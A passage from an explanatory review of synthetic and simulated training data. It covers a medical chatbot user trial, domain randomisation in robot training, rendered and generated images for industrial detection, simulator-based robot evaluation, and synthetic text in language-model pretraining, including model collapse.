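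The larger loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34.0% of which were correct. Participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

In one pair of conversations, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages, but only the person who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign. A real patient may not know to mention such a detail, which a written case would include.

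The written cases were therefore unrealistic, because they contained everything a doctor would need to know. Exam questions have the same flaw. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions as the cases. On some topics, a model scored above 80% on the exam, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the corresponding case right. Exam scores barely correlated with how well people did.

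The results also bear on the drift argument. When tested without users, GPT-4o chose the right action about 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3, but real users of either model did not do significantly better or worse than the control group. The ranking did not clearly reverse, so a developer who chose GPT-4o for its higher score would not have chosen a worse model, but the score difference would have brought users little or no measurable benefit.

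Doctors have had similar trouble using AI. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, although the AI alone did better. In another study, a language model only slightly improved doctors' diagnoses, and again the model alone did better. So lack of medical training can't be the whole explanation for the participants' difficulties.

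The participants were not ill, and each received £2.25 for taking part. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to think clearly. The cases covered common conditions, for which a search engine may work especially well. A chatbot might be more useful for rare conditions.

The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and today's models are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but did not know whether users would benefit. The models could already name a condition in about 95% of the full cases, so more medical knowledge could do little to improve that. Users would gain more from questions about missing symptoms, followed by a clear statement of which possibility mattered most. Newer models may do this better, but exam questions and complete written cases cannot measure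 it.

### Simulated patients

Trials with more than a thousand people are slow and expensive, so developers often test medical chatbots on simulated patients instead. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o as the patient. They gave it each case, told it that it had no medical knowledge and asked it to describe the symptoms in everyday language. It had ten conversations with each of the three models about each case, 300 in total.

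The simulated patients did better than the real participants on both tasks, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right action 57.3% of the time. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong about which action to take.

A simulation that overstates success could still be useful if it showed which cases real people find difficult. To check this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line for each model, using the simulated patients' score on each case to predict the real users' score. For the course of action, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on a case, real users scored only two or three points higher on average.

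These slopes make the simulation look somewhat worse than it was. The simulated scores were nearly all 0% or 100%, while real people's scores varied less from case to case, so the slopes would have been well below 1 even if the simulation had ranked the cases perfectly. This does less to explain the slopes for naming conditions, which were −0.01, −0.01 and −0.17. There, the simulated scores did not help predict which cases real users would find difficult. Each line was fitted to only ten cases, but even with that uncertainty, none of the three slopes is likely to be above about 0.5.

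One probable reason is that the simulated patient has access to the whole case. A language model also keeps its medical knowledge when told to act as if it had none, so it may mention the important symptoms first and recognise the right suggestion. Real participants often did neither. Using one model for every patient also removes most of the differences between people, such as how much they write and how much they trust a chatbot.

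Bean and colleagues tested only one model and one set of instructions in the patient's role. A simulator that withheld details or misunderstood advice as often as people do might predict people's results better. Developers who want to build one can learn how often people do these things from the trial's conversations, which Bean and colleagues have made public.

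## Simulated images and robot training

A tray of screws or a robot arm is easier to simulate than a human patient, because its shape, lighting and movement follow equations that a computer can solve. To make a labelled image, developers start with 3D models of the objects, often from design files that a factory already has. The software places the models in a scene, adds lights and a camera, and calculates the colour of each pixel. It stores every object's position, so it can draw an exact box around each screw without a human labeller.

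Robot training also needs a physics engine, a program that calculates how objects move when forces act on them. A policy, the program that controls the robot, receives simulated sensor readings and selects a movement. The engine calculates how that movement changes the scene over the next fraction of a second, and the cycle repeats. In reinforcement learning, the policy's score rises with progress and falls with mistakes such as dropping an object, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its score. Training can take millions of steps, which would be slow on a real robot and might damage it.

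The synthetic-to-real gap has several sources. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that rendered images tend to have less fine texture than real ones. Real cameras also add noise and blur. Physics engines often leave out slack in gears, the bending of rubber and wear on parts. A simulator also produces only the kinds of scene its developers thought of, so a robot trained on intact boxes may not encounter a torn one until it is deployed.

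Developers can try to shrink the gap between simulation and reality by measuring the real equipment and simulating it more exactly. Domain randomisation instead varies the simulation so widely that reality looks like one more variation.

### Domain randomisation

The best-known early demonstration is by Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained networks to locate simple objects on a table from a single webcam image. Earlier researchers had randomised a simulator's physics, or rendered scenes with mostly realistic materials, but Tobin and colleagues used only crude, unrealistic surfaces. They produced each training image as follows:

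1. Place the target at a random position on the table, with up to ten other objects.
2. Give every surface a random texture, which can be a plain colour, a gradient between two colours or a checker pattern.
3. Choose the number, position and shininess of the lights at random.
4. Move the camera within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm, turn it by up to 0.1 radians (about 6°) in each direction, and change its field of view by up to 5%.
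5. Render the image, add random noise, and record the target's true position as the label.

A network can't learn to find the target by its colour, because the colour changes at random from one image to the next. It has to rely on the target's shape and size, which stay the same.

On 480 real photographs, the networks located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. Many had been pretrained on ImageNet, but those trained from scratch did about as well, given enough simulated images. The error was smaller in simulation, at 0.3 to 0.5 cm. Still, the networks were accurate enough for a robot guided by two of them to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, even in heavy clutter.

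Tobin and colleagues then removed parts of the method. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. With exactly 1,000 sets, training on 10,000 images was hardly better than training on 1,000 images. When they kept the random colours but left the other objects out of training, the error on cluttered tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

### A robot hand trained in simulation

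Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, applied the idea to physics as well as appearance. Ordinary software calculated which faces of the cube to turn, and the policy had to learn to turn them with a five-fingered robot hand without dropping the cube. The team automated the choice of how much to vary each property of the simulation, which they had spent months tuning manually in earlier work.

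Gravity, for example, starts at a single value. From time to time, the algorithm sets gravity to the upper limit of its current range, draws every other property at random from its own range, and records how well the policy does. After enough of these runs, it compares the average result with two thresholds. If the average is above the higher threshold, the upper limit rises by a fixed step, and if it is below the lower threshold, the limit falls. The algorithm adjusts the lower limit, and the limits for every other property, in the same way. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams.

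Akkaya and colleagues measured the amount of variation as

H = (1/d) · Σ log(upper limit − lower limit)

where the sum runs over all d properties. They tested its effect on a simpler task, turning a block to one target position after another, up to 50 times in a row. The table shows the average number of successes over 500 simulated trials and ten real ones.

| How the ranges were set | H | In simulation | On the real hand |
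|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | at most −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, same training time | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, much longer training | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The difference in H between the first and last rows means that a typical range was at least twice as wide (e^0.741 ≈ 2.1). The last policy also had far more training, so comparing the first two rows is fairer.

Those two rows also show the kind of reversal the drift argument requires. The policy with hand-set ranges did slightly better in simulation but much worse on the real hand. The simulated test used the same hand-set ranges as that policy's training, so it could not expose the weakness. Ten real trials is a small number, but the difference of 10.6 successes is nearly three times its standard error.

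Randomisation mattered even more for the network that estimated the cube's position from camera images. Without it, the network misjudged the cube's orientation by 3.95° in simulation and 128.83° on real images, which is no better than the average error of about 126.5° from random guessing. With randomisation, the errors were 6.52° in simulation and 7.81° on real images.

The policy for the Rubik's cube trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. In ten trials on the real hand, it succeeded six times at a level equivalent to solving a cube that needs 15 face rotations, and twice at the hardest level, 26 rotations. Sensors built into the cube reported how far each face had turned. When the system had to judge this from cameras too, it reached the easier level twice and never reached the harder one.

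The policy seems to use its memory to infer the physics of the cube it is holding. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, and erasing its memory partway through slowed it down again. So training on widely varied simulations can produce a policy that adjusts to new conditions, as well as one that ignores irrelevant details.

These two projects are the main counterexample to the idea that training data must look real. Their simulations included a checkered table that looked nothing like a photograph and a cube falling under an unrealistic gravity of 14 m/s². The training data worked because they covered the differences that mattered in use. Accuracy still helped, as Akkaya and colleagues improved performance significantly by recording the real hand's movements and correcting the simulated tendons to match. They made little effort to match the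 cube and relied on randomisation there.

### Realistic surfaces and random ones

Factories are a good place to test whether realistic rendering would do better. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, a project from Mercedes-Benz and German universities, Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to find 32 kinds of small part, such as screws, washers and pneumatic fittings, some of which differ mainly in size. They trained each detector on 4,000 rendered images and tested it on 508 real photographs containing 19,672 labelled parts.

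A detector draws a box around each object it finds. Researchers compare this box with the true box by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. The lenient measure used here counts a box as correct if this ratio is at least 0.5. Average precision then summarises the detector's precision at different levels of recall. The strict measure averages this score over minimum ratios from 0.5 to 0.95, so a detector scores higher when its boxes fit more closely.

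Araya-Martinez and colleagues compared several ways of making the 3D models:

| Shape | Surface | Lenient score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design file | Random materials | 95.1 | 82.9 |
| Design file | Realistic materials chosen by hand | 92.5 | 80.3 |
| Scan of the real part | Random materials | 92.8 | 80.6 |
| Scan of the real part | Scanned surface | 86.6 | 75.2 |
| Design file | AI-generated from a photograph | 85.9 | 74.6 |

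Replacing the scanned surfaces with random materials raised the lenient score by 6.2 points. The paper attributes this to the shadows and lighting that a scan captures from the room where it was made, which the detector learns to expect. Realistic backgrounds didn't help either. Scans of the test surroundings gave a lenient score of 92.1, against 92.5 with random backgrounds.

Placing the parts realistically did help. Removing the physics simulation, which dropped the parts and let them settle, from the best configuration caused the largest loss in performance. Matching the real camera's optics helped too. Even the random materials were physically plausible, unlike the checker patterns of 2017. These results support randomising the surfaces of objects, but also show that some features of a scene are worth copying accurately.

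The same experiments show the danger of testing on synthetic images. The detectors trained with random and with hand-chosen materials both scored 99.3 on the lenient measure when tested on held-out rendered images, but their scores differed by 2.6 points on real photographs. A developer with only rendered test images would have overestimated both detectors and had no reason to prefer the better one.

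### Generated defects and spills

Inspectors look for damage, which is rare, irregular and absent from design files. In *SynSur*, Kühn, Pommeranz and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add pits to photographs of undamaged ball screws, a type of machine part. They adapted the generator with 100 real examples of pits, produced 1,000 candidate images, and kept 420 after filtering for quality. A second model labeled the pits by outlining them.

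They then trained three detectors on different mixtures. They repeated the process for scratches on phone screens. The table gives strict scores from 0 to 1 for the longest training run on each mixture.

| Training data | YOLOX, pits | YOLOv26, pits | LW-DETR, pits | YOLOv26, scratches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All real images | 0.595 | 0.652 | 0.666 | 0.953 |
| Synthetic only | 0.294 | 0.393 | 0.456 | 0.500 |
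| Half the real images replaced | 0.568 | 0.641 | 0.642 | 0.913 |
| All real, plus as many synthetic | 0.606 | 0.659 | 0.661 | 0.908 |
| All real, plus twice as many synthetic | 0.588 | 0.646 | 0.663 | 0.934 |

Synthetic images were a poor replacement for real ones, and adding them to real images helped little. YOLOX's gain from 0.595 to 0.606 is smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs of real-only training (0.020), and it disappeared when the synthetic share doubled. Adding synthetic images also doubled the number of training steps. When Kühn and colleagues compensated by halving the passes through the data, YOLOX scored 0.589, slightly below real-only training. Synthetic images may help more when real ones are scarcer, as with some medical scans.

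Much of the loss from synthetic-only training came from poorly placed boxes. YOLOX's score fell only from 0.865 to 0.730 on the lenient measure, but from 0.685 to 0.148 when a box had to reach an overlap ratio of 0.75. The detector still found many of the pits, and small errors in the automatic outlines could explain why its boxes fit them poorly.

This may also explain much of the contrast with SynthRender, whose synthetic-only detector scored 82.9 out of 100 on the strict measure. SynthRender's labels came directly from the geometry of the scene, and its developers could vary the position, lighting and material of every part. The pit generator had learned from 100 examples, and the filter then favoured images that resembled real pits, so both steps probably favoured likeness over variety. The tasks also differ in difficulty, and Araya-Martinez and colleagues did not train a detector on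 real images alone, so it is unknown how much performance their detector lost by training on synthetic images instead.

Generated images were more useful for detecting spills on factory floors. For *SynSpill*, a project with Siemens Energy, Baranwal, Voelker and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 images of factories with oil and other leaks. A person chose where each spill should go, for instance under a valve, and the generator painted it in. The researchers used 100 private factory photographs to test two sizes of a model that handles both images and text. The models scored 0.34 and 0.49 after training without the synthetic images, and 0.66 and 0.71 after training with synthetic and public images together.

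This is a much larger gain than any in *SynSur*, perhaps because the models had so few real spills to learn from. But Baranwal and colleagues did not test training on synthetic images alone. They also used 150 private factory photographs to guide the generator's style, and their whole private collection, including the test set, was only that size. They say they held some images back from generation, but it is unclear whether these included all 100 test images. If some test images were used, the generated factories may look more like the test sites than like a new customer's factory.

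### Variation and a few real images

Hofmeijer and colleagues conclude that greater variation often helps more than greater visual realism, though they do not rank the causes of the gap by size. One of the two studies they cite for this comes from Araya-Martinez's group, so SynthRender is not fully independent confirmation. Hofmeijer and colleagues also describe work on military vehicles in which detection improved when many simulated images were added to a few real ones, and improved further when the simulated images were more varied.

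A few real images can also make a large difference. Adding one real image to the 4,000 rendered ones raised the score of SynthRender's best detector from 95.1 to 97.1 on the lenient measure, and adding ten raised it to 98.8. With ten real images, the version with hand-chosen materials reached 98.7, so random materials had almost no advantage left. Labelling even one image can take a lot of work, since a single photograph in this collection can show 64 parts.

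Hofmeijer and colleagues say it is still unclear why so few real images help so much. One possibility is that the real images stop a detector from relying on rendering artefacts. They also cite evidence that detectors trained on real and on synthetic images differ mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features such as edges into whole objects. A few real images might be enough to adjust those combinations, while relearning the simple features would take many more.

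The survey also warns that domain randomisation can't guarantee coverage, because some real conditions are hard to predict.

### Robots trained on simulated and real data

Many robot policies now learn by imitating demonstrations instead of by trial and error. Developers record people steering the robot, then add simulated demonstrations. *HyperSim*, a system for training robots to handle objects, uses a common formula for the mixture (*HyperSim* (2026) calls α the co-training ratio):

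training loss = α · (loss on simulated data) + (1 − α) · (loss on real data)

α is the probability of drawing a simulated example at each step. Suppose a developer has 1,000 simulated demonstrations and 150 real ones of similar length. If every demonstration is equally likely to be drawn, α is 1,000/1,150, or about 0.87. Setting α to 0.5 would make each real demonstration appear about 6.7 times as often as each simulated one.

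In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025), which covers six tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid, adding two kinds of simulated data to real data raised average success on the real robots from 45.3% to 83.2%. A good part of this gain came from one task, closing a door, where success rose from 10% to 100%. The average for the other five tasks rose from 52% to 80%. When each kind of simulated data was added alone, average success was 81.1% with data designed to match the real tasks more closely and 76.8% with more general data.

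Adding simulated data can keep improving a robot's performance even after there is as much simulated data as real data. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) reports that in tests on physical robots, the success rate of a method called Diffusion Policy rose from 60% to 80% on one task and from 30% to 50% on another when the ratio of simulated to real data increased from 1:1 to 5:1. Another method, ACT, failed on both tasks at every ratio, possibly because it could not handle contact between objects.

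The choice of method also matters in *Real2Render2Real* (2025), which describes a way to render new demonstrations from scans of real objects. The researchers trained two policies to put a mug on a coffee maker, using 150 real demonstrations, 1,000 rendered ones or both. Combining them raised Diffusion Policy's success rate from 40.0% to 86.7%. The other policy, π0-FAST, scored 73.3% on real data, 80.0% on rendered data and 73.3% on both. These percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so the differences for π0-FAST may reflect a single trial.

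Robots may benefit more than the pit detectors because a simulator can supply new situations, such as a mug in a different position, along with movements that work there. The pit generator mostly produced variations on damage already in the real images. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

### Predicting real success from simulated tests

Testing a robot takes time, space and someone to reset the objects after every attempt, so developers would like to test policies in simulation too. But simulators are not yet widely trusted as substitutes for real tests, according to *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026). The paper proposes checking whether a simulator ranks policies correctly, whether its scores rise and fall with real ones, and whether the same changes in conditions cause failures in both settings. A simulator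 can pass one check and fail another. Passing the ranking check also doesn't make the scores accurate, since a simulator that always halved the success rate would still rank policies correctly.

Many recent simulators are world models, networks trained on video to predict the next camera image from the current one and the robot's action. In *RoboWorld* (2026), one such simulator ranked eight policies in nearly the same order as RoboArena, a leaderboard based on tests with real robots. Running all eight took 100 hours on a data-centre chip. The match improved with more simulated trials, so a poor match in a small test may be partly due to chance.

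Absolute success rates are harder to predict. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review, describes a world model based on Google's video generator Veo. For the strongest policy tested, the model's predictions correlated with real results at 0.86 across different kinds of unfamiliar conditions, but were too low overall. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports strong correlations between simulated and real results on four tasks, though a gap remains. That test used starting positions like those in the simulator's training data, so it provides little evidence about new surroundings.

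Some checks are much smaller. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), a benchmark that turns videos of real robots into simulated scenes, compared three policies on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two succeeded and one failed, both in simulation and in reality. A direct check of the whole benchmark would require rebuilding the scenes in the videos with the same objects, surfaces and camera positions, which is the work the benchmark is meant to avoid.

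Average scores can also hide differences in how robots behave, a problem that *R2S-Eval* (2026) finds in much of this research. Two policies may each fail half the time, one because it grips badly and the other because it picks up the wrong object. *SIMPACT* (2025) looks at individual attempts instead. Its system tests possible movements in simulation before the robot acts. Simulated and real outcomes agreed in 89% of cases, but the rate varied by task. In 15% of attempts at pivoting an object and 20% of attempts at shaping dough, the robot succeeded in simulation but failed in reality. Such errors especially harm a planner, because it picks the movements that look best in simulation, including those that look good only because the simulation is wrong.

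A developer can correct a biased simulator by running some of the same trials on a real robot. Suppose a policy succeeds in 12 of 20 real trials, or 60%. In simulated copies of those 20 trials it succeeds 80% of the time, and over 2,000 simulated trials in more varied conditions, 70%. The 20 trials were evidently easier than average. A simple estimate of the real success rate in the wider conditions is

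60% + (70% − 80%) = 50%

*SureSim*, a method covered in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, combines real and simulated trials to calculate a confidence interval for the real success rate. How much the simulated trials help depends on their correlation, r, with the real outcomes. The standard statistical version of this correction scales the adjustment to r, and a very large number of simulated trials then multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − r². This makes 20 real trials as informative as about 105 if r is 0.9, but only about 22 if r is 0.3. In *SureSim*'s own low-correlation test, the simulated trials did not improve precision.

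## Language models trained on machine-written text

A simulator can compute how light and objects behave, but no equations describe what people write, so synthetic text usually comes from a language model trained on human writing. Developers use it because good web text is running short. Most synthetic text goes into pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens.

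### Forms of synthetic text

In the simplest method, a developer gives a model a topic and asks for a textbook chapter, story or blog post. Cosmopedia, a public collection made this way, has more than 39 million documents. The topics may come from real web pages, but everything else comes from what the model has learned. If the model has learned something false, nothing in the process corrects it.

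In rewriting, a model turns a real document, such as a web page, into clearer prose, a list of questions and answers, or a table. The page supplies the facts and the subject, so rewritten pages can cover as many subjects as the web does. The model may drop details or add mistakes, however. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study by the data company DatologyAI, reports that rewriting had become the dominant method by 2025. It lists the developers of Kimi K2, Grok and GPT-5 among those reporting substantial use of rewriting or gains from it.

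For problems with definite answers, developers can have a model generate solutions and keep only those that a checker accepts. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) describes an early example, STaR, which generated step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems, discarded the incorrect ones and trained on the rest. The checker adds information the generator lacked about which attempts were right. But a checker that tests only the final answer will also accept bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by chance, as a random guess does a quarter of the time on a multiple-choice question with four options.

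Checking solutions for correctness also changes the mix of easy and hard problems in the training data. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones, and tries 1,000 of each kind once. The checker keeps 900 easy solutions and 100 hard ones, so hard problems fall from half of the collection to a tenth. If the model instead tries every problem 20 times and the developer keeps one correct solution per problem, about 880 of the 1,000 hard problems remain (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88).

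Imitation trains a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, learned from explanations written by GPT-4. The data are only as accurate as the stronger model, so the smaller model learns the stronger model's mistakes as well as its skills.

### Model collapse

Once machine-written text is common on the web, new models will train partly on the output of older ones. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when this repeats over many generations, and called the result model collapse. The models first lose rare content, and later their output hardly resembles the original data and often varies much less.

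Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They first trained OPT-125m further on the real articles. Then they gave it each 64-token block of the articles and had it write the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next generation of the model trained on that dataset and wrote another, and so on. They ran the whole sequence five times.

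They measured performance on real articles by perplexity. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Training on the real articles lowered OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations did worse. The paper gives the loss in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is hard to reconcile with a starting value of 34. In *Position*, a review of research on collapse, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) estimated from the curves in an earlier version of the paper that the final perplexity was 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. On any of these readings, the later models still predicted the articles much better than OPT-125m had before training on them. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the loss in performance was minor.

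The text itself deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about English church towers, the first model continued with architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but they also began to produce text it would never have generated. Part of the narrowing may come from Shumailov and colleagues' use of beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so avoids rare wording from the start.

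Rare content can disappear even if every model copies its training data's frequencies perfectly. A word that occurs once in a large corpus has about a 37% chance of being absent from a new corpus of the same size drawn from those frequencies. If it is absent, no later generation can bring it back. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) derives how long words last under these conditions. By its formula, a word that occurs once has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations, one that occurs ten times has an 82% chance, and one that occurs 100 times is almost certain to survive.

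### The Gaussian example

The same loss occurs with a normal (Gaussian) curve. Draw 100 numbers from a curve with variance 1, fit a new curve to them, draw 100 numbers from the new curve, and repeat. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the curve that makes the sample most probable. For n numbers x₁ to xₙ with average m, this gives

fitted variance = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − m)²

The numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true centre of the curve, so the fitted variance is too small on average, by a factor of (n − 1)/n. With 100 numbers that factor is 0.99. Each generation starts from the previous fit, so the losses multiply:

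expected variance after 100 generations = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a normal curve's variance shrinks to 37% of the original and its centre stays the same, values near the centre remain common but extreme values almost disappear. The share of values more than two original standard deviations from the centre falls from 4.6% to about 0.1%.

Most runs lose more variance than this average suggests, because a few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull the average up. The median run keeps only about 13% of its variance.

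Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the estimate, so the expected variance stays at 1 in every generation. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. This happens because random errors multiply, so a variance that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends up 1% lower (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). With the corrected estimate, the median run keeps about 36% of the variance after 100 generations.

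How fast this happens depends on the sample size. Suresh and colleagues show that the number of generations before the variance nearly vanishes is roughly proportional to the number of samples. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar calculation for a model of word frequencies and conclude that, with as much text as the web holds, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Both calculations assume that each model fits its data almost perfectly. OPT-125m did not fit its data that closely, and its output deteriorated within nine generations.

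### Replacing data and accumulating it

In these examples, each generation's output replaces all the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that earlier data on the internet remain available after a model is trained. They study what happens when developers keep the real data and add each generation's output to them.

They proved their result for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns its weights from T real examples whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². It then labels the same inputs again, with fresh noise of the same size, and the next model trains on the result. After n generations, the expected error beyond the unavoidable noise is

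data replaced: c · n

data accumulated: c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which is always below c · π²/6

where c = σ²d / (T − d − 1). An earlier paper had proved the result for replacement. With ten inputs, 111 examples and a noise variance of 1, c is 0.1:

| Generation | Error, data replaced | Error, data accumulated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.163 |
| No limit | grows without bound | at most 0.164 |

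Accumulation limits the error because each new batch is a smaller share of the data. The tenth batch makes up a tenth of the data, so its noise has a tenth of the effect on the weights and a hundredth of the effect on the squared error. By the hundredth generation, only 1% of the data are real, yet the error has hardly risen since the tenth generation.

The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the inputs are uncorrelated and never change, and that every generation adds the same amount of data. It also requires keeping the old data. If developers discard the real examples but generate a larger synthetic set each time, the error still grows without bound, though only logarithmically.

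Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. Performance on held-out stories worsened when they replaced the earlier data with generated text, and stayed level or improved when they added generated text to it. Their "real" data were TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment used no human-written text. Accumulating data worked less well for a model that generates pictures of faces. Its error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

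### Objections to the accumulation result

An error can grow even if it is bounded. In the regression example, the limit is 64% above the error of the first model, which trained only on real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the same criticism of accumulation in general, that the final model is worse than one trained purely on real data.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. They also study linear regression, but their synthetic labels follow a slightly wrong rule instead of only containing extra noise. More data average out noise but not a wrong rule. If synthetic examples remain a fixed share p of an ever larger training set, the error levels off at about

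p² × (error of a model trained on unlimited synthetic data alone)

At a share of 1%, this floor is 0.01% of the synthetic-only error, and at 30% it is 9%. The theory therefore establishes a limit, but at small shares it matters only if the synthetic data are very bad or the developer needs extreme accuracy. The same paper reports GPT-2 experiments that support the theory, using a collection of stories that were again machine-written.

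The theory also assumes that the real data come from the same distribution the model will be tested on. Web text does not meet that condition for a chatbot, so replacing some of it with text closer to the intended use could reduce the error, a possibility the formula excludes by assumption.

Much of the dispute over "model collapse" comes from different definitions of the term. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to error that grows without limit. They expect no catastrophic failure as long as developers keep real data and improve their filtering, but they expect models to lose an unknown amount of rare content. Schaeffer was also a lead author of the accumulation paper, so their review is not an independent assessment of it.

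More recent work examines which sources and which content are at risk. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's output. A model in such a network can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the data come from a model with stable sources of its own. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) forecasts the chance that a generator's coverage of rare content will fall below a chosen level within a given number of generations. This forecast is more useful than average error to a developer worried about coverage of a minority dialect or a rare disease.

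### Mixing real and synthetic text in pretraining

Most developers have real text and one generation of synthetic text, and must decide how much of each to use, which is a simpler choice than the one in the collapse experiments. To study this, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). The models had 100 million to 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens.

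Kang and colleagues compared training sets with 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% synthetic text. The real text was unfiltered pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. A seven-billion-parameter model produced three kinds of synthetic text: pages rewritten in clear, encyclopaedia-like prose, pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters. They scored the resulting models by validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. The unseen text came from 14 kinds of English writing and a set of Wikipedia articles.

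Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on web text. At the larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text needed only a fifth to a tenth as much data as web text alone to reach the same loss. Textbook chapters alone gave notably worse results than web text. A mixture with 33% textbooks outperformed pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with 67% did not.

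In a further search over about 400 models, the best share of rewritten prose was around 30%. This figure is approximate because the search tested no shares between 20% and 50%. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in the smaller runs and rose with scale.

Kang and colleagues compared rewritten text with unfiltered web text, so rewriting may have helped largely by cleaning up messy pages. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used web text that a filter had already selected for educational quality. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores, out of 100, across 12 benchmarks. Training on DCLM, the best web-only dataset, gave an average of 13.77.

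| Web pages rewritten as | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Scores from repeated runs differed by up to about half a point, which puts the tutorials' lead over DCLM in doubt, but not the mathematical problems' lead. All four mixtures clearly beat the filtered web text they contained, which scored 11.82 alone. Even rewritten pages of low educational quality helped, raising the score to 12.99 when they made up half of the training set.

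Kang's group found that the best share of synthetic text was about 30%, while Niklaus and colleagues found that it was between 60% and 80%. The studies used different source text and styles of rewriting, but the choice of measure probably matters too. Kang's group used validation loss, which measures how well a model predicts all kinds of ordinary writing. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks made up mostly of questions, and much of the synthetic text consists of questions and answers.

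The studies agree more closely on the generator, finding that a larger one helps only up to a point. Kang and colleagues found that text from a model with 8 billion parameters was better than text from one with 3 billion, but that 70 billion brought no further gain. Niklaus and colleagues saw little benefit beyond one billion for most kinds of rewriting. Variety in the text seems to matter more than the generator's size. Qwen 3 began 7,619 of 10,000 mathematical problems with the same word. SmolLM2 followed the instructions less reliably, and only 68% of a sample of its outputs had complete solutions. But its text varied more, and models trained on that text scored higher.

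*BeyondWeb* tested larger models, with up to eight billion parameters, on 14 benchmarks. Its rewritten text raised the largest model's average score by 7.1 percentage points over RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection, and by 2.6 points over the best rival synthetic dataset. DatologyAI, which produced the dataset, sells data preparation. It rewrote carefully selected pages, so some of the 7.1 points may come from the selection. More surprisingly, simply summarising web pages worked about as well as Cosmopedia's text written from scratch. Much of the benefit of synthetic textbooks may therefore come from packing more information into each token, which developers can also do while working from real pages.

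### From benchmark scores to real use

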